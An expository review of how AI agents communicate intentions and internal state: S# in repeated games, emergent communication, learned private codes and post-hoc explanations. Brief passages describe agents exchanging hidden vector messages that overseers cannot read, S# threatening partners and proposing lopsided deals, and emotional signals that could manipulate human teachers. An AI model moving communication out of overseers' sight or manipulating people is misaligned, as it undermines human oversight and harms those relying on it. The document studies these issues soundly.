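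In the first study, players could not talk to each other. Twelve people played the algorithm on a computer and 24 played each other, and none of them knew who or what their partner was. The second study had 48 new people. Half of them played the algorithm, with the Nao robot standing in front of them and speaking for it. The robot gave 12 of these people only feedback on past events, and gave the other 12 feedback and also announced plans. The remaining 24 people played each other and talked freely. Everyone played about 50 rounds of each game and earned money in proportion to their points. The table shows how many of the 12 pairs in each group had settled on the most cooperative outcome by round 50.

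| Person's partner | Maze | Block Game |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, silent | 5 | 1.5 |
| Algorithm, feedback only | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Algorithm, feedback and planning | 9.5 | 9 |
| Another person, silent | 3 | 2 |
| Another person, talking | 12 | 7 |

(The halves presumably stand for pairs that were divided between two outcomes.)

Over the last ten rounds, the algorithm earned significantly more with both feedback and planning talk than in silence (p = 0.003), but not with feedback alone (p = 0.234). People also rated the robot as more intelligent when it announced plans, but not when it only gave feedback. Even with planning talk, payoffs in the maze pulled ahead only after about round 35.

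The difference makes sense given what a partner can already see. Both players observe every move and know the payoffs, so a person who has just gone through Gate A already knows that this hurt the robot. The partner can't see which expert the algorithm has selected, or whether that expert is making an offer or carrying out a punishment. These states determine the robot's next moves, so they are the ones worth voicing. Feedback does hint at future moves, since S++ tends to keep a satisfactory strategy and "Excellent!" suggests that the current one will continue, but the hint was apparently too weak. However, planning talk also includes requests to the partner, and part of its effect may come from the requests themselves.

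With only 12 people per group, these figures are uncertain. The fairest comparison is between the two groups that heard the robot. If the halves in the maze are rounded in favour of planning, 10 of 12 pairs cooperated against 5 of 12. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about a 9% chance of a gap this large if planning talk made no difference. The same calculation for the Block Game gives between 4% and 10%, depending on the rounding. The two games are not independent tests, because the same people played both. Comparisons with the silent algorithm are weaker still, since its 12 partners came from the earlier study and played without a robot in front of them. The rise from 5 to 9.5 could partly reflect the robot's presence.

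### Cooperation with and without talk

Crandall and colleagues then ran three studies of S# and its early version, with 220 participants and 472 repeated games in all. In the last study, 66 volunteers played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game, in which the players do best by taking turns getting the higher payoff. The interface hid whether the partner was a person or S#. Only some pairs could send messages.

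Talk doubled the proportion of rounds with mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. It also helped pairs start cooperating sooner. Afterwards, people who had been able to talk gave S# and human partners similar ratings for intelligence, clear intentions and useful messages, and thought S# was human about as often as they thought real people were. Crandall and colleagues detected no significant difference on any of these points, though a modest one could go undetected in a study of this size. S# still talked differently from people, sending more threats and hateful messages and less praise.

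Pairs of S# cooperated more than human pairs or pairs of a human and S#. Even without messages, two copies of S# cooperated as often as people who could talk, so much of their success came from S#'s strategies rather than its speech.

Crandall and colleagues attribute the gap between S# and people to two habits, loyalty and honesty. S# rarely left mutual cooperation once it was established, whereas many people did and almost always lost points as a result. S# also derives its verbal commitments from what it intends to do, so it "typically carries out the plans it proposes", while a sizable portion of the participants broke some of their commitments. Crandall and colleagues estimated that human pairs would have cooperated nearly as much as pairs of S# if everyone had been loyal and honest but otherwise behaved as before. It is a strong assumption that the rest of their behavior would have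 stayed the same, because people whose partners never broke a promise would probably have played differently from the start.

*Predicting Plans and Actions in Two-Player Repeated Games* (Mathema, Goodrich and Crandall, 2020) reports how often people lied in 24 Prisoner's Dilemmas from the earlier research, half of them between two people and half between a person and S#. It counts a lie whenever a player proposed one action and then took another. In seven cases, the players lied about 51% of the time. The remaining people lied 18.6% of the time.

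One of the published games shows S#'s honesty in practice. Mutual cooperation gave each player 60 points and mutual defection gave each 20, while a lone defector got 100 and the other player nothing. After a round of mutual defection, the human went back to cooperating and S# defected again. S# then said it forgave the human and proposed alternating between rounds in which only S# defected and rounds in which both cooperated, in that order. It threatened to punish the human for refusing. In the same round, the human proposed that both players always defect, but then cooperated. S# defected, as it had announced. In the next round, S# proposed mutual cooperation, and both players cooperated.

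S#'s words matched its moves in both rounds, while the human's proposal did not match the human's moves. But the deal S# announced would give S# an average of 80 points and the human 30. High-fidelity signals help a partner predict what an agent will do, but the deal they announce may still be bad for the partner.

### Talking versus telling the truth

Comparing S# with a silent copy of itself does not show that people benefited from the *truth* of its messages, because speech also makes a partner seem more engaged, adds threats and makes a specific proposal. A better test would give S# the same lines at the same rate, but have it announce a randomly chosen plan instead of the selected expert's plan. None of these studies included such a control, which would match the random speaker from the Stag Hunt.

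Pairs of S# offer some indirect evidence that proposals raise cooperation. Talk increased cooperation between two copies, and because S# responds to proposals but not to praise or insults, the proposals must have been responsible. However, the designers programmed S# to act on any acceptable proposal until its partner proves unreliable. People have no such built-in rule, so proposals may affect them differently.

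In *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People*, Oudah and colleagues varied wording and behaviour separately. Ninety-six people each played four games of 50 rounds, half of them with S# and half with EEE#, and met a different persona in each game. The three personas that spoke all got more cooperation and higher payoffs than Thumper, the silent one, even though one of the three, Biff, insults its partners.

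Surprisingly, Carnegie's apologies and compliments did no better than Spock's bare reports on cooperation, payoffs, character ratings or people's wish to play again. Biff's insults did lower its character ratings. People seem to have cooperated because of the reports of events and plans, which all three speaking personas gave. The added style seems to have mattered mainly when it was offensive.

Speech mattered more for S# than for the milder EEE#. After a partner exploited it, S# retaliated in the next round 76% of the time, while EEE# did so only 27% of the time. Oudah and colleagues found that people trusted the silent S# less than the silent EEE# and thought it more of a bully. The difference in trust disappeared when the algorithms spoke, presumably because people take unexplained punishment for hostility. People earned less with S# than with EEE#, yet they rated the two equally highly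 when both spoke as Carnegie or Spock, so people may accept a worse deal if it is explained well.

In a second experiment, with 48 people, Oudah and colleagues compared the full S#, speaking as Carnegie, with polite, rude and silent versions that could not announce plans. The full version earned more and got more cooperation than any of the others, and people found its intentions the clearest. The polite version without plans did no better than the silent one on any measure. It still thanked its partner, apologised and urged cooperation, but these messages were not tied to a particular course of action.

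This is the best evidence that people respond to the plan and not just to the chatter. But the versions without plans also could not read their partners' proposals. The polite one opened the game by asking what the partner thought they should do, but could not use the answer. Some of its failure may therefore come from its inability to use proposals. No version announced false plans, so the experiment shows that plans help but not that they have to be true. False plans would probably soon lose their effect, since over 50 rounds people can check each announcement against the next move.

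### Inferring the state from outside

If S#'s messages really depend on its internal state, an observer should be able to work backwards from them. Mathema and colleagues built such an observer. It keeps a probability for every state in every expert's state machine and revises these *beliefs* twice a round, once after the players' messages and once after their actions. Each revision has the form

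new belief in z ∝ P(o | z) · Σ P(z | z′) · old belief in z′, summed over the previous states z′,

where o is the message or action that S# has just produced. The sum allows for S# having changed state since the last observation, and the chance of each change also depends on what both players said or did. The first factor favours states that would have produced o.

S#'s messages can indicate which strategy it is following when its actions don't. Suppose S# is equally likely to be following a fair trigger strategy or a fair expectant follower. Both experts cooperate as long as the partner does, so S#'s moves don't show which one it is following. Now suppose, with invented figures, that the trigger strategy opens with a threat 95% of the time and the follower 5% of the time. An opening threat then raises the probability of the trigger strategy from 0.5 to 0.95. The partner learns, without having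 to betray S#, that betrayal would bring punishment.

On the recorded games, the observer correctly identified whether S# was following a leader (a trigger strategy) or a follower about 88% of the time. Its accuracy at predicting actions was:

| Player | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| S# | 89.05% | 85.62% |
| People, all | 88.45% | 88.02% |
| People who lied less often | 93.31% | 92.2% |
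| People who lied about half the time | 68.35% | 70.59% |

Adding messages to past actions removed nearly a quarter of the errors in predicting S#'s next action. Messages hardly helped predict people's actions in general, and they made predictions worse for the frequent liars. This is roughly what one would expect if S#'s speech is more closely tied to its behaviour than people's speech is to theirs. However, the gain for S# is only 3.4 percentage points and comes from 12 games, and past actions alone already predict most next actions.

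The observer also had an advantage over any human partner, because Mathema and colleagues built it from S#'s own state machines. Its accuracy shows how much someone who knows the code can infer from the signals and moves. The 88% for plans is hard to judge without knowing how often S# followed each type, since always guessing the more common one might also score well. The observer identified S#'s goal correctly every time, but this was trivial because the only expert with a goal other than maximising its payoff never starts in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

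Simple rules also predicted players' moves well. Tit-for-Tat, which predicts that a player will copy the partner's previous move, came close to the observer's overall accuracy. Half of the players took the same action in more than 75% of rounds, which makes prediction easy. When Mathema and colleagues looked only at games with more varied play, their observer did significantly better than the simple rules.

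### Where hand-coding stops

The experiments support the mapping in the setting its designers built it for. Crandall and colleagues tested S# with people in only five games, though they chose these to represent different kinds of conflict. In the last study people didn't know they were playing a machine. The robot study partly addresses this concern, because participants could see that a robot was talking and most still cooperated.

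S#'s vocabulary is fixed. In the persona experiments, people could write up to 30 messages of their own, but Oudah and colleagues asked them to make proposals only from a ready-made list. If a participant explained that a defection had been an accidental click, S# could not take the explanation into account. For S#'s own messages, the designers wrote a handful of wordings for each event, partly so that repetition wouldn't reveal that it was a machine. Adding more wordings would make S# sound less mechanical, but it would not let S# express anything new.

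S# also needs accurate payoffs, including its partner's. Suppose S# has the partner's payoff for betraying a deal worth 3 points recorded as 5, when it is actually 3. If the partner betrays the deal, S# will accuse it of profiting, announce a punishment and carry it out, although the partner gained nothing by the betrayal. The messages meet the standard of fidelity because they match S#'s internal state and next action, even though that state contains the wrong payoff.

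Something similar happens if S# can't observe its partner's moves clearly. Nearly all its events depend on comparing what the partner did with what the plan required. If S# observed only its own payoff, and luck affected that payoff, it could wrongly classify an unlucky round as a betrayal. Crandall and colleagues studied only games of *perfect information*, where this cannot happen.

More players would complicate both the language and the calculations. A proposal specifies one of four combinations when two players have two actions each, but one of 1,024 when there are ten players, and phrases like "you get the higher payoff" no longer identify a deal. Threats also become harder to make, because a punishment aimed at one defector may hurt players who kept their word. Crandall and colleagues leave larger groups and imperfect information to future work, along with games whose payoffs change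 from round to round.

The most basic limit of hand-coding is that designers have to anticipate each useful strategy and work out how to describe it. Crandall and colleagues credit part of S#'s success to its rich set of experts, and found that removing experts tends to narrow the range of partners and games it can handle. MBRL-1, the expert that learns its strategy, shows the difficulty. With a partner who always cooperates, it quickly learns always to defect. No designer wrote that strategy in advance, so there was no offer or threat to attach words to.

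Crandall and colleagues would reply that the mapping is much broader than a list of phrases suggests, because the principles behind it recur in every repeated game they consider. S++, which underlies S#, performed well across all classes of two-player, two-action games, which have 144 distinct structures. They say that this and S#'s success with people give them "some confidence" that the results will generalise.

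That is a good answer to the worry about new games, at least for two players who know the payoffs. It doesn't help with an agent that learned to play well without calculating fairness or tracking punishment, because its designers would have no such internal states to translate into signals.

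## Message channels learned by deep networks

A deep network turns an observation into an action layer by layer. The first layer multiplies the numbers in the observation by learned weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple function. Later layers do the same with the previous layer's output, until the network has a score for each action. The numbers in between, called *activations*, make up most of the agent's internal state. Training adjusts the weights to increase the agent's reward, but it doesn't label the activations.

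Unlike S#, a network that has learned to retaliate has no list of experts to select from and no punishment state to look up. Its retaliation comes from weights that also shape the rest of its behaviour. Even if a designer worked out which activations rise before the network retaliates, the resulting dictionary would probably fail after retraining, because starting from different random weights usually produces a different internal arrangement.

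Researchers can have agents learn the mapping through training instead of coding it by hand. They give the agents a channel and reward them for doing the task, and the messages take on whatever meaning helps. The result is called *emergent communication*.

### Messages as extra actions

In the simplest version, sending a message is another action an agent can take. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) named this *reinforced inter-agent learning* (RIAL) in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent is a network with a memory that estimates the future reward from each possible move and, separately, from each possible message, then usually picks the highest-rated of each. Both sets of estimates come from the same hidden layer, but no rule makes the move and the message agree.

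Foerster and colleagues tested it on a riddle. Every day a warden picks one of several prisoners at random and takes him to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch and may flip it, so its position is a one-bit message to whoever comes next. He may also declare that every prisoner has now been in the room. The group gains 1 point if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong.

A prisoner gets no reward for setting the switch helpfully unless the next visitor reads it correctly, and the next visitor has no reason to read it until its position means something. Random trial and error rarely produces both behaviors at once. With four prisoners and a limit of ten days, a single prisoner has 4^88,572 possible policies. RIAL solved the riddle for three prisoners, but for four, RIAL agents that each trained their own network did no better than agents with no switch.

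### Gradients through the channel

The second method, *differentiable inter-agent learning* (DIAL), gives the sender much more detailed feedback than whether the round went well. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would alter the error. Ordinarily these gradients stay inside one agent. During training, DIAL replaces the message with a direct connection between the two networks. Gradients of the receiver's error flow back through this connection into the sender's network, where they show how to change the message to reduce that error.

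Foerster and colleagues use a small game to show why this matters. The sender sees a random bit, the receiver sees another, and the receiver must answer according to whether the two bits match. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Before any code exists, each message is followed by wins and losses equally often, so RIAL's estimate for every message is 0 and the sender has nothing to learn from. The gradient in DIAL also depends on what the receiver saw and did in that round, so the contributions from wins and losses no longer cancel and a code can begin to form.

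A direct connection carries real numbers, but the finished agents may send only bits. DIAL bridges the difference with a unit that behaves differently in training and in use:

- in training, the message is logistic(m + noise), where the logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1;
- in use, the message is 1 if m is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

The noise had a standard deviation of 2 in most of the experiments. If the sender outputs m = 1, noise can easily move it to anywhere from −3 to 5, so the receiver gets a value between 0.05 and 0.99, which is useless. If the sender outputs m = 8, the same noise leaves the received value above 0.98. The sender can get information through only by pushing its outputs to the two extremes, where rounding the messages to 0 or 1 changes little. Without noise, the outputs stayed bunched in the middle.

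DIAL did best on the four-prisoner riddle when all the prisoners ran copies of one network. For the three-prisoner version, Foerster and colleagues worked out what the switch positions meant by sampling 1,000 games and fitting a decision tree to them. After the second day, one position meant that one prisoner had visited so far, and the other meant that two had. A first-time visitor who found the switch in the second position could safely declare that all three had visited. In another task, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to tell each other which it was, one bit at a time. DIAL found a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn.

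Copies of one network process messages in the same way from the start, but a person and a network do not. DIAL also needs access to the receiver's internal calculations, which a person can't provide. It needs shared goals too, since it trains the sender to reduce the *receiver's* errors.

### Signalling without listening

For several years, researchers mostly judged learned message channels by whether reward rose when they added one. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, asked for finer measures of two separate conditions, positive signalling (messages depend on what the sender observes or does) and positive listening (messages change what the receiver does).

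One measure of signalling is *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) · log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ], summed over all actions and messages.

It is 0 for the random speaker in the Stag Hunt, about 0.2 for the fairly reliable one, and 0.69 for both the honest speaker and the consistent liar (using natural logarithms).

Listening is harder to measure. Suppose the payoffs change every round, the sender always announces its move truthfully, and the receiver always gives the best reply. The receiver uses every message, but because the best reply to "I will play 1" is sometimes 1 and sometimes 2, its actions look unrelated to the messages when pooled over many rounds. Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed the *causal influence of communication*, which holds one game fixed, feeds the receiver each possible message in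 turn, and measures how much the probabilities of its actions change. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand. An agent that reacts to a single message and ignores all the others meets the definition.

Lowe and colleagues then trained pairs of agents on simple games with random payoffs, in which the players' interests partly conflicted. Both agents saw all the payoffs and exchanged messages before acting. The agents appeared to communicate. Speaker consistency reached 0.202 in the two-action games, about the same as for the fairly reliable speaker in the Stag Hunt, and plots showed one agent clearly announcing its next move.

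The receivers, however, hardly reacted. In 89% of two-action games, and in nearly all the larger ones, the influence of the messages was within 2% of its lowest possible value. Lowe and colleagues then retrained the agents under altered conditions to find where the consistency came from:

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
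| Receivers get random messages in place of the real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message outputs left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Messages predicted actions just as well when no receiver saw them, and nearly as well when the weights of the message output were random. The dependence came from the layers that the message and action outputs shared, and most of it vanished when the two had separate networks. To choose between two actions, the network's last hidden layer has to separate games that call for action 1 from those that call for action 2, so any other output computed from that layer will tend to differ between the two groups.

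The receivers had little reason to use the messages, since they could predict the other agent's move about as well from the payoffs alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents ignore messages they need. Lowe and colleagues don't claim that this failure is common, but they suspect it can arise wherever actions and messages share layers, which is a common design.

An accidental signal of this kind could still be useful to a person watching the agent, because it reveals what the agent is about to do. But training does nothing to preserve it. A small change in the architecture removed it, and losing it would not have changed the reward.

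Lowe and colleagues also warn against testing a channel by switching it off, because networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, even if the channel carried no information. A better test substitutes a real message from a different situation. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to two language models that each held one of the two facts needed to answer a question. The models passed each other four vectors instead of text. They answered 80.8% of questions correctly with the right message and 46.8% with a message from another question, so the receiver was using the message's content.

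### Getting a channel started

The babbling equilibrium is a practical obstacle for these learners, because a speaker whose messages are only slightly informative may get no response and no reinforcement. Agents commonly get a small bonus for acting unpredictably, so that they explore. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this bonus makes the problem worse by pushing the speaker back towards random messages.

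Eccles and colleagues turned the two conditions into training objectives. The signalling bias rewards a speaker for using all its messages about equally often overall while being fairly predictable in each situation. They aimed for a middling level of predictability because training got stuck when they asked for complete predictability. With four messages and four equally likely situations, a speaker that uses a different message for each situation meets both demands. A speaker that picks messages at random is too unpredictable, and one that always repeats the same message leaves the others unused. The listening bias rewards a listener for acting differently from how it would if its messages were blanked out.

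The biases were tested on two tasks. In one, two agents each see a handwritten digit and the listener must name the sum, which it can guess correctly 10% of the time without communication. In the other, Treasure Hunt, one agent can find treasure in a set of tunnels but only its partner can reach it. The agents learned separately, with no gradients passing between them. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which useful communication appeared.

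| Training | Digit sum | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0% | 28% |
| Listening bias | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling bias | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

A bias on one agent gave the other something to learn from. With the listening bias, for example, the speaker's potential gain from the channel rose before the listener's did. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener produced no useful runs on the digit task because, Eccles and colleagues explain, a speaker can maximise its influence without looking at its own digit.

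Overriding the channel in Treasure Hunt with a constant symbol associated with one tunnel tested whether the partner used the messages. In a typical run, the partner reached that tunnel in 36 time steps instead of 101. The code was crude, though, because the finder in that run mostly reported whether there was treasure in the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the others.

The biases get agents to use the channel, but they reward any dependence, so a speaker could satisfy the signalling bias by reporting something irrelevant to the task. In *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, Bhatt and Buro (2021) instead had the sender choose the message that would best identify its situation. Suppose two situations are equally likely, and the sender's policy gives message A a 60% probability and message B 40% in situation 1, but A 90% and B 10% in situation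 2. If the sender always chose the more probable message, it would send A in both situations. But a listener who hears B can be 80% sure of situation 1, compared with 40% after hearing A, so the sender uses B for situation 1 and A for situation 2. In small cooperative games, this rule led to the best joint policy in nearly every run, while ordinary learners often ended up with worse ones.

### Self-interested negotiators

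In all of these successes, the agents shared a reward. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues had two networks divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each was given its own values for the items but not the other's. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. In some versions, the agents could see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. In others, the proposals were hidden and the agents could exchange only strings of arbitrary symbols, a form of cheap talk.

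Selfish agents negotiated well with visible proposals, but cheap talk did not help them. They obtained 75% of the best possible joint reward with it and 77% without communication, and they mostly sent the same symbol repeatedly. Agents rewarded for the sum of both payoffs reached 99% with cheap talk and 95% without communication. That gain is small, but the content of the messages is stronger evidence that these agents used the channel to communicate. A classifier that read the messages recovered the second agent's private values 81% of the time, but the first agent's only 26% of the time, where chance was 20%. The agents had apparently taken different roles, with the second reporting its values and the first working out the division.

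Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge, and cited Crawford and Sobel as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. This overstates the theorem, which allows coarse messages when the divergence is moderate. Condorelli and Furlan's table learners later found such messages by trial and error. The selfish negotiators may also have failed because they had no memory of earlier games, which meant that a liar faced no consequences. Cao and colleagues suspected that repeated play would help. They described S# as heavily engineered, with predefined speech acts and hard-coded effects, and wondered whether a learning algorithm could discover the same result.

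Sharing a language beforehand seems to matter a great deal. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports on negotiations between language models, which already have words for offers and needs. Talking raised their joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2% under competitive conditions. The networks in Cao's experiment, by contrast, had to invent a language while bargaining in it.

### Private codes

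People usually cannot read a learned channel, even when it works, because any consistent relabelling of the symbols would work equally well, as with Sally's code words. In the digit task of Eccles and colleagues, the speaker has 20 messages for ten digits. That allows about 670 billion perfect one-to-one codes, and nothing in training favours one that a person would guess. Agents trained with different partners have the same trouble reading each other's messages. In one of Cao's experiments, several agents learned to talk with the same partner, and each pair used the symbols differently.

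Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, tested whether simulated robots from separate training runs could use each other's signals. A drone saw which of four sectors held a goal and sent one of four symbols to a ground vehicle that had to drive there. Partners from the same training run succeeded 98% of the time, but partners from different runs succeeded only 14% of the time. The best translation Chauhan and Bera could construct between the symbols left at least 77% of this gap, so the codes differed in more than their labels.

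Their theory suggests one reason why codes can be hard to interpret. When a channel is narrow, the best message contains only what the receiver needs to choose an action. If the vehicle should turn left for two of the sectors and right for the others, "left" is a better one-bit message than a partial description of the goal's position. In their tests, at the same message size, codes meant to describe the situation lost 47% of the value of communicating. A person reading an efficient code would need to know the receiver's options as well as what the sender observed.

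Chauhan and Bera also compared learned codes with a hand-written one in a harder task, where two robot arms move an object and only one arm knows the target. Each sender had four symbols. Over 25 runs, the arms succeeded 94% of the time with the hand-written code, 56% with the learned code, and 49% with no messages, so the learned code had no detectable benefit over silence. RIAL did somewhat better, at 69%. Success rose to 86% when the learning pair started with a receiver trained on the hand-written code. Learning agents could evidently maintain a useful code on this channel but rarely discovered one. Hand-written codes are not always better, however. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) reports an efficiency penalty of about 50% for a predefined code compared with a learned one. People would have found the learned code harder to read, since a classifier could identify the sender's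 situation from its symbols only 58% of the time, against 100% for the predefined code and 25% by chance.

The same choice arises with language models. They can communicate in text that people understand, but turning internal activations into words discards information. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore passes one model's final activations to another, after a fixed mathematical transformation that aligns them with the second model's inputs. This matched or beat the best alternative in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task. As with DIAL's training channel, the messages are lists of real numbers, so a person overseeing the agents can no longer follow the conversation by reading it.

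### Training a channel to use human words

Other researchers train agents to communicate with a fixed vocabulary. In Chauhan and Bera's experiment, a sender did much better with a receiver that already had a code, and human listeners always have one. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to act and to use a small human-defined language at the same time. In one task, predators with a narrow field of view must find and catch prey on a grid. Hand-written rules turn each observation into a description of where any visible prey is, using words such as "North" and "Center".

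Each agent learns from a weighted sum of four objectives. The first two, choosing good actions and estimating future reward, are standard in reinforcement learning. The third trains the agent to reproduce the correct description of what it sees, word by word. The fourth trains it to understand descriptions by giving matching observations and sentences similar internal representations and mismatched ones different representations. All four adjust the layers that process observations. Shared layers had made the signals of Lowe's agents readable by accident, but here the designers share layers on purpose so that learning to describe the prey also helps the agent hunt it.

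Toquebiau and colleagues found that these agents outperformed several kinds of emergent communication across their tasks and worked better with unfamiliar partners. One rival method kept the messages as lists of numbers but trained them to resemble numerical representations of the correct descriptions. Such messages are closer to language, but people still can't read them directly. On the listening side, a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes small, fast policies that learn to act on a human teammate's free-form messages after a separate network has compressed each message into a short list of numbers.

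The designers no longer hand-code the rule that links the agent's activations to its words, but they still choose the vocabulary, decide which features of each task to mention, and write the rules that generate the examples. This is feasible when the task involves prey on a grid, where the correct description follows from the observation.

Teaching agents to report their intentions is much harder. Toquebiau's agents learn to report what they see, and training never checks their messages against what they do next. An agent could correctly report prey to the north and then walk south. To teach it to announce its plans in the same way, designers would need examples that pair its internal state with a correct description of its plan, and a deep network does not provide those descriptions.

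## Explanations extracted from trained agents

Researchers can also look for those descriptions in a trained network without changing it. The field of *explainable AI* tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. An explanation is *post hoc* if someone adds it after the system has learned its policy. Training has already fixed the link from state to action, so the researcher only has to construct the link from state to message.

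It is hard to know whether an extracted explanation is right, because there is usually no correct explanation to compare it with. Researchers instead use either mathematical measures or studies of how people respond, and the two can disagree. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers on the field's open problems and found no agreement on what an explanation is and no established way to evaluate one.

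### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a cleaning robot turns left at a junction, and there is a vase on the right. "It's avoiding the vase" is a *plausible* explanation because it sounds right. It is *faithful* only if it reflects the process that produced the turn. It would be unfaithful if, for example, the robot turns left at every junction because most of the dirt in training lay on the left. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) notes that post-hoc methods can explain a decision without following the reasoning that led to it. They are therefore prone to giving explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

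The decisive test is to change the part of the internal state that the explanation refers to, keep the robot's surroundings the same, and see whether the explanation and behaviour change together.

| Behaviour | Explanation | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes to match | Both depend on this state |
| Changes | Stays the same | The explanation comes from somewhere else |
| Stays the same | Changes | The explanation reports a state that the behaviour doesn't use |
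| Stays the same | Stays the same | Neither depends on this state |

The words "to match" are important in the top row. If someone weakens the network's representation of the vase, the robot should become more willing to turn right, and the explanation should stop mentioning the vase. The change to the network also has to be modest, because a network pushed far outside its normal range may behave unpredictably. Lowe and colleagues gave the same warning about switching off message channels.

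Sado and colleagues describe research by Hase and Bansal, who tested whether explanations helped people predict what a system would do. The explanations people rated as good were not necessarily the ones that helped, so ratings can't replace this test.

### Signals from learning quantities

Some of a reinforcement learner's internal numbers, such as the estimated value of each action, need no decoding because the learning algorithm defines them. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005) proposed that a learning program should use gesture, gaze and hesitation to show its human teacher its internal state. The paper's simulated robot, Sophie, learned kitchen tasks from rewards that a person gave it. Oudah and colleagues cited Sophie for pausing when several actions had similar values. For example, Sophie hesitates if the best two actions have values of 0.80 and 0.78, but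 goes ahead if the values are 0.80 and 0.20.

Sophie's hesitation passes the intervention test because the same values determine both the pause and the action. Lowering either the 0.78 or the 0.80 to 0.20 shortens the pause, and lowering the 0.80 also makes Sophie choose the other action.

In one version, Sophie looked at an object before acting on it, and looked for longer when it was less certain. A teacher could then step in before a mistake. Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn a task when people could guide it in advance as well as reward it afterwards, according to the website CogSci Summaries. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page recommends that agents use gaze to show what they intend to do next, because people adjust their rewards as their understanding of the agent changes.

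Another of these numbers is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between what the agent expected from an action and what it now has reason to expect:

δ = r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here r is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the action taken, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the next one, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. The agent learns by moving Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards removing the error. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, turn this error into a signal for human teachers by averaging its size over the last N steps:

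Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_N|) / N.

They tried it on a simulated cleaning robot with N = 5, γ = 0.95 and a learning fraction of 0.1. The robot earned 0.5 for cleaning a patch of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. Suppose all its estimates are 0 when it first cleans a patch. The error is 0.5, so Insight rises to 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 if nothing else has happened recently, and the estimate for that step rises to 0.05.

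If the robot takes the same route again and the steps after the patch are still worth nothing, the error at the patch is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The step *before* the patch earns no reward, but it now also produces an error, 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Insight is then about 0.0995, almost the same as before. The robot has acted as it did the first time, but the value of the patch has begun to spread back along the route.

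Human teachers tend to miss this kind of progress. Hilpert and colleagues analysed 816 statements from people who had watched such a robot, some of whom concluded that it wasn't learning. In the simulations, Insight peaked during roughly the first 2,400 steps, before any visible rise in reward.

Vases produced the highest average Insight. Hilpert and colleagues call this a "trauma" pattern, though they warn against taking the word literally. They explain that the robot learns to avoid vases, so its estimates for them get few chances to improve and its errors stay large. The exit is worth just as much in absolute terms, but the robot keeps returning to it, so its error shrinks.

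The number accurately reflects the learning process, but "Insight" is too strong a name for it. Since the formula ignores the sign of the error, a teacher can't tell a pleasant surprise from an unpleasant one. A large error also doesn't always mean that the agent is learning something useful. If a tile gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, the robot's estimate settles near 0.5, and every later visit still produces an error of about 0.5 although there is nothing left to learn. S#'s expressions of pleasure had the same weakness, since real events triggered them but the wording was too strong. Hilpert and colleagues did not test the signal with people, and they caution that designers could use emotional signals to manipulate teachers, for example by mimicking distress to get more feedback.

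### Reward decomposition

An action's value shows how much the agent favours it but not why. *Reward decomposition*, which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues studied in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, splits the reward into named parts, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the reward types c.

The agent still picks the action with the highest total. Take the cleaning robot at its junction, with four reward types and invented values:

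| Reward type | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.65 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| Breakage | −0.10 | −0.60 | +0.50 |
| Exit | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Battery | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| **Total** | **0.95** | **0.55** | **+0.40** |

The last column is a *reward difference explanation*. It is complete, but with twenty reward types it would be too long to use. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also introduced the *minimal sufficient explanation*, which keeps the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Going left has disadvantages of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The advantage in dirt, 0.15, is too small to outweigh them, but the advantage in breakage, 0.50, is enough by itself, so the short explanation is that the robot went left to avoid breaking something.

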